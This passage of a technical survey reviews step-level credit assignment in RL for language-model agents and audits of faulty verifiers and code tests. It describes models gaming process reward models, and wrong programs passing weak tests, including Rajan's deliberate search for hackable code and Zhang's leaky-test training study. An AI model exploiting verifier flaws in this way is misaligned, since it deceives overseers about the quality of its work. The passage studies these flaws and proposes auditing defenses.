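After 400 steps of GRPO, the reported improvement over the original model is nearly 14% on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level questions, and nearly 10% on average over four tests. These figures include the effect of GRPO itself.

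### Crediting steps in hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapt the hindsight weight h/π from the simulated tasks, which compares an action's probability given the outcome with its probability beforehand. Their method, HCAPO, needs no separate hindsight model. It puts the successful outcome into the language model's prompt and measures how probable the model then finds each action it took:

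score = exp(average log-probability of the action's tokens / temperature)
weight = score / average score of all steps in the episode
step credit = weight × discounted return

HCAPO limits the weights to a fixed range, normalizes the step credits within the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage. In successful episodes, it sets negative step credits to zero.

The denominator of this weight is a weak substitute for π. Suppose a successful episode has two steps. The first is obvious, with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the model knows the outcome. The second is an unusual choice, and knowing the outcome raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.2. The exact weights h/π are 1 and 4. At a temperature of 1 and before the limits apply, HCAPO divides by the mean of the two hindsight probabilities, 0.55. Its weights are 0.9/0.55 = 1.64 and 0.2/0.55 = 0.36, so the obvious step gets the larger weight.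 Tan and colleagues justify the substitution by noting that π is the average of the hindsight probability over all possible outcomes, but their method averages over different steps with a single outcome.

The method also leaves much of the original problem unsolved. In the successful five-step rollout, the arithmetic mistake keeps its +1.73, and HCAPO can only add credit to the other steps. If the reward for failure is zero, every step of a failed rollout has a step credit of zero before normalization, so the hindsight scores cannot separate the four sound steps from the wrong one.

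With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it still raised the success rate from 66.1% under GRPO to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps increased the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%.

### Shrinking unreliable step credit

When several rollouts pass through the same state, an agent can compare what happened after each action there. An earlier method, GiGPO, adds this comparison to the GRPO advantage with a fixed weight. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this comparison can go wrong. In two successful WebShop runs, the agent correctly clicked the flavour the customer wanted. It finished one run in 8 steps, but browsed further in the other and took 23. Because later rewards count for less, GiGPO gave the same click +3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one.

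AdaStep multiplies the step credit by a weight w that depends on how far the action explains the return. Let A = R − (group mean) be the estimated step credit, where R is the return that followed, and let A\* = Q − V be the true advantage. The best weight minimizes the expected squared error:

E[(wA − A\*)²] = w² E[A²] − 2w E[A A\*] + E[A\*²]

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w\* = E[A A\*] / E[A²]. Suppose N independent rollouts pass through the state. The group mean includes the rollout's own return, so for a given action, A averages (1 − 1/N)A\*. The numerator is therefore (1 − 1/N) Var(Q), where Var(Q) is the variance of the action values under the current policy. The denominator is (1 − 1/N) Var(R), because squared deviations from a sample mean fall short of the variance by the same factor. The factor cancels:

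w\* = Var(Q) / Var(R) = Var(Q) / [Var(Q) + average variance of R for a fixed action]

In the two-action example, the agent that picks each action half the time has action values of 0.7 and 0.5. Each lies 0.1 from their mean of 0.6, so Var(Q) is 0.01. The variance of the reward is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the weight is 0.01/0.24 = 0.042. This shrinks the credit for a success from +0.4 to +0.017 and for a failure from −0.6 to −0.025. If the success rates were 0.95 and 0.05, the weight would be 0.2025/0.25 = 0.81.

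In the first case, shrinking cuts the expected squared error from 0.23 to 0.0096, but giving no step credit would have an error of 0.01. The formula mostly discards a single noisy result. Over thousands of rollouts, the noise would average out without shrinkage, while shrinkage would still reduce the average step credit to 4% of the true advantage. The rollout's own score, including any luck in it, also keeps its full weight. AdaStep therefore falls back on GRPO's coarse credit when later events dominate, as it did for the click, which received +1.07 and +0.35.

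To estimate w, the agent needs at least two different actions in a state and at least two returns for each. When returns differ but there are too few data to meet this requirement, Wang, Wu and colleagues use a weight of 1. This is an odd choice for a method designed to discount limited evidence, but it worked best on WebShop, where success was 82.4% with a default of 1, 80.1% with a default of 0 and 77.0% with the average weight from other states.

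They tested three models on three sets of tasks, with three training runs each, and AdaStep had a higher average than GiGPO in every case. The lead ranged from about half a point to 9.4 points. Two of the task sets and one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also appear in the HCAPO study. These are the success rates that each study reports for that model:

| Study | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, new method |
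|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| AdaStep | 80.5 | 97.7 | 66.1 | 82.4 |

AdaStep has higher scores than HCAPO, but its experiments do not include HCAPO, so the gap may reflect different training settings. With credit smoothing, HCAPO scores within a point of AdaStep on ALFWorld. InT is even harder to compare with them because it works on mathematics problems with reference solutions.

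### Errors in step-level scores

Judgments of individual steps can themselves be wrong. Zou and colleagues measured the effect by randomly flipping their labels for helpful and unhelpful steps:

| Labels flipped | Preference task | Hard troubleshooting task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 30.3 | 23.3 |
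| No labels, ordinary PPO | 18.3 | 21.3 |

According to Zou and colleagues' theory, the first-order benefit of the labels is proportional to 2 × accuracy − 1, with accuracy weighted by each step's influence on the update. This is the same kind of factor as the 1 − 2f for flipped groups of rewards. Scores fell broadly as the theory predicts, but the preference task did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%, so chance differences between runs must be large. Flipping 10% of the labels halved the score in that task, although Zou and colleagues describe the method as robust to noise.

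Random flips are also milder than errors a language model can learn to exploit. Many designers train a *process reward model*, a network that scores each step of a solution, and a language model can learn to produce whatever steps the network scores too highly. If the network sometimes gives points to useless steps, adding more of them can raise the total reward, as wandering did in the task with a faulty verifier at every step. With the adjustment that Zou and colleagues use, extra steps do not raise the total, because the additions and subtractions cancel within each rollout. An agent could still learn to ask for new but irrelevant facts, since those questions also count as helpful.

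Xu and colleagues note that rewards for individual tool calls have often led agents to pursue those rewards at the expense of the final result, so they kept a single outcome reward. Yang and colleagues left process reward models, which score individual steps, out of their comparison because they take a lot of resources to build and no high-quality ones were available for the Qwen3 models. An earlier series, for Qwen2.5-Math, required about three million rollouts. Yang and colleagues also point out that even an accurate process reward model only identifies a bad step, and the model being trained still has to find a better one.

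## Audits of reward signals in use

Audits measure the errors that verifiers make in practice by comparing their results with a more reliable judgement, whereas in most of the training experiments above, researchers added the reward errors on purpose. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a known solution mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while tests of computer code both reject correct code and accept incorrect code.

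### Correct answers that mathematics checkers reject

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, on more than 250,000 mathematics problems. The language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered each problem four times, and the checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models rechecked these answers. Both accepted 87,000 (38.5%), which the researchers counted as mistaken rejections. They read 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on one. This check does not show how many mistaken rejections the two models missed.

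The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, whereas ρ− is a share of correct ones. The model wrote roughly a million answers, of which the checker accepted 774,000. If it was right to accept all of them, ρ− would be 87,000 out of 861,000, or about 10%. If some of the accepted answers were wrong or in the wrong format, ρ− would be higher.

Gupta and Joshi report a similar figure for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, along with rates for two verifiers that are themselves language models:

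| Verifier | Tested on | ρ+ | ρ− | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Answers that include artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

If the errors were random, all three would still move training in the right direction. In a one-step choice, training with the judge, whose J is 0.50, would take about four times as many tries as training with a perfect verifier. Rule-based checkers do much worse when answers are less structured. In mathematics they accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that the share fell below 60% on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset with more varied answers.

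In practice, the errors are systematic. Xu and colleagues traced most of them to words in the answer, formatting, and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence that mistaken rejections cluster within groups of rollouts for the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may partly explain the clustering.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests checkers without a second judge. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection is a mistake. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the kinds of rewrites they are meant to handle. Excluding 2,000 synthetic reference answers narrowed the range to between 57.5% and 88.3%. Two of the configurations are settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. In the library's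 default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the mistaken rejections. These figures don't estimate ρ− in training, because a model does not produce every rewrite equally often, but they suggest that ρ− can depend heavily on a setting that papers seldom report.

One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It ignores relative differences of up to one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. Xin gave it 1,287 answers that were off by one. The checker rejected all 1,081 with a correct answer below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a larger one, for an overall false-positive rate of 16%.

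Mistaken rejections also occur during training. Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 hard problems and found that the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts on average. Early in training, the checker accepted no rollouts for half of the problems, while the language models that rechecked the answers accepted none for only 35%. GRPO therefore learned nothing from the 15% of problems whose correct rollouts were all rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, checking rejected answers a second time raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

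### Wrong programs that code tests accept

A few tests can't cover everything a program might do, so some wrong programs pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model search for such programs in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A program counted only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the reference solution when executed. The model found one for 11 tasks (22.4%), and a stronger model found one for an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs. In R2E-Gym, a set made for training, such programs passed the tests for between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks.

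Other papers quote shares of 25% to 28.5% from an earlier version of this audit. The 22.4% would have been 28.6% without the comparison with the reference solution, because on three more tasks the supposedly wrong program was the reference solution itself.

Even the revised figure is the share of tasks on which a deliberate search succeeds, not the rate of wrong rewards. A program can differ from the reference solution without being wrong, and in just 4 of the 49 tasks, the first model's program differed in a case that the problem description mentions. The tasks were also the first in the dataset and came from only two software projects.

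Rajan also checked existing solutions that developers had kept because they passed the tests, which are closer to what a model encounters in training. Among 873 solutions from the SWE-smith dataset that were not copies of the reference, a language model judged 60 to be wrong, or 6.9%. With a second model's review included, the share is between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on whether both models must agree. In R2E-Gym, the first model judged 26 of 485 solutions wrong, or 5.4%. No person labelled any of the cases.

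These figures are the shares of rewarded solutions that are wrong, which can differ greatly from ρ+. Suppose ρ+ is 0.1 and the tests accept every correct solution. If a model solves 20% of tasks, 29% of its rewarded solutions are wrong, but if it solves 80%, only 2.4% are.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Rajan cites two OpenAI audits of benchmarks that measure how well models write software. The first covered 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. For at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, the tests reject correct solutions. That share can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because models fail more often on problems with faulty tests. If the other 362 problems had no such fault, the share across all 500 would be 16%. The second audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, are broken. The benchmark's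 maintainers repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version. Both benchmarks exist to compare models, so neither audit is evidence about the rewards developers use in training or the effects of faulty rewards on training.

Stricter tests can accept fewer wrong programs but reject more correct ones. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to exclude wrong programs, 61.9% of them failed on the reference solution.

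### Training on tests with natural errors

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how such errors affect training, and registered the main comparisons before collecting the data. The two arms of the experiment differed only in the tests that determined the reward. One arm used the original tests from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with about three tests each. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem, which reject many programs that the original tests accept.

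In both arms, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, using five random seeds per arm. Zhang then tested the models on 292 other problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, always using the generated tests.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On the held-out problems, the arm with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance to treat the effect as small if the bound stayed below 1.5 points.

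Training raised scores on the held-out problems only slightly. Both arms gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points over all 292 problems. The experiment cannot rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of that gain. But the comparison may favour the stricter arm, because it trained on the same kind of tests later used to score it.

Some of the generated tests are also faulty, so a program that fails them may still be correct. Zhang therefore used written rules to classify all 2,821 of the first model's recorded programs that had earned a reward but failed the generated tests. Of these, 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The others included correct programs that a faulty test had rejected and programs that ran out of time. The estimate was initially 68.84% and fell as Zhang refined the rules. Zhang labels this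 part of the analysis exploratory.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models. The gap again stayed within the margin for DeepSeek-Coder, but for Llama the interval on the MBPP problems alone was too wide to fit within that margin.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely rewarded programs judged truly wrong | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Rank correlation between an audit before training and false rewards in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
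| Difference in false-reward share between flagged and other problems, in points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |

The last two rows show an audit that Zhang ran before training and that took little compute. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang counted how many passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. For the first model, the audit flagged 77 of the 250 problems. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs for those problems were false positives, compared with 2.1% for the rest. The 18 worst problems accounted for about half of all false positives, so repairing the tests for a few problems could remove many false positives.

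### Why the persistent errors did little measured harm

A weak test, like a wrong entry in an answer key, produces the same error every time, but only on its own problem, so the model had no trigger word to learn. Even on a single problem, the model did not keep writing the same wrong program. For the most common persistent error, all 55 programs that Zhang judged truly wrong were different.

GRPO also did little to push the model from correct programs toward wrong ones. If a group contains both a correct program and a falsely accepted one, they receive the same reward and therefore the same advantage. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program was a false positive, so all of the positive credit went to wrong programs.

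Zhang also sampled new programs from the untrained models to check whether 11 persistent errors predated training. For nine of the errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' falsely accepted programs as among the trained models'. Zhang concludes that the weak tests mostly accepted mistakes the models already made and did not cause new ones, though this explanation is also exploratory.

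Equal advantages may become harmful in longer training. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, training would eventually settle on a falsely accepted program for a problem if that program started out more common than the correct one. Zhang looked for this trend in 800-step runs with DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, using three seeds per arm. The share of groups in which only wrong programs earned a reward did not grow. For Llama, though, the test would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

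The experiment also provides little evidence about larger models or longer tasks. A stronger model may find more programs that pass the tests without solving the problem, as happened in Rajan's audit, although the models in that audit had instructions to look for such programs.

### A wrong label in the training of Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the company's large language models, includes a geometry problem with a correct answer of 24 cm². A faulty label consistently gave a higher reward for 48. In the published excerpt, the model's reasoning arrives at 24 several times and switches between the two numbers, but its final answer is 48.

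Anthropic traced the wrong answer to a feature in the network that was already active while the model processed the problem statement. This suggests the model had memorized 48 for this problem, even though it could still do the calculation. Anthropic says it often saw such switching on problems with incorrect labels. The case shows that leading models are trained on some wrong labels, but not how common those labels are.

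### Error rates change with the policy

An audit measures error rates on a fixed sample of answers. The false-positive rate, ρ+, is an average over the kinds of wrong answer in the sample, so it changes when the model starts making different mistakes, even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose a verifier accepts half of all near-misses and rejects all other wrong answers. If near-misses make up 10% of the model's wrong answers, ρ+ is 5%, and it rises to 40% if training increases that share to 80%.

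The error rate shifted this way when Egashira and colleagues planted near-miss errors. For verifiers in ordinary use, the clearest evidence comes from those that work without a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, so its ρ+ was 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one. At 0.83, J is positive only if the verifier rejects fewer than 17% of correct answers. The comparison is between different models, not stages of one model's training.

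Two other results in the survey do come from training. One run rewarded the model for agreeing with its own majority answer. The accuracy of this reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. In another study, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

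Gupta and Joshi describe drift in checkers that use a reference answer as a hypothesis. Xu and colleagues report that the share of training problems with at least one mistaken rejection rose to about half by the end of training, but this share is cumulative, so it would rise even if the error rate stayed constant.

Zhang's data are better evidence, though the paper does not present them this way. For the first model, about 15% of rewarded programs were false positives both early and late in training, while the share of programs that earned a reward rose. A growing share of the wrong programs therefore earned a reward. For example, if half of all programs are correct and 15% of the rewarded ones are wrong, the tests accept 18% of the wrong programs. If 70% are correct and the 15% is unchanged, the tests accept 41%. This pattern would be expected if training removes the mistakes that the tests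 catch and leaves the others.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that what a designer observes during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is in general not enough to detect incorrect answers that the verifier accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing correct ones. They propose auditing some of the current policy's answers during training and using the results to correct the update. If the correction outweighs the verifier's push toward errors, it makes falsely accepted answers less likely and correct ones more likely at the current policy. This worked in experiments with one-step choices and with a language model, even though they audited only some of the answers.

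An audit of a reward signal must be large enough to catch an error while it is still rare. If 1% of rewarded answers exploit a new flaw, a random check of 100 rewarded answers has a 37% chance of finding none of them. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a check of about 300 answers, and the designer has to repeat it as the policy changes.
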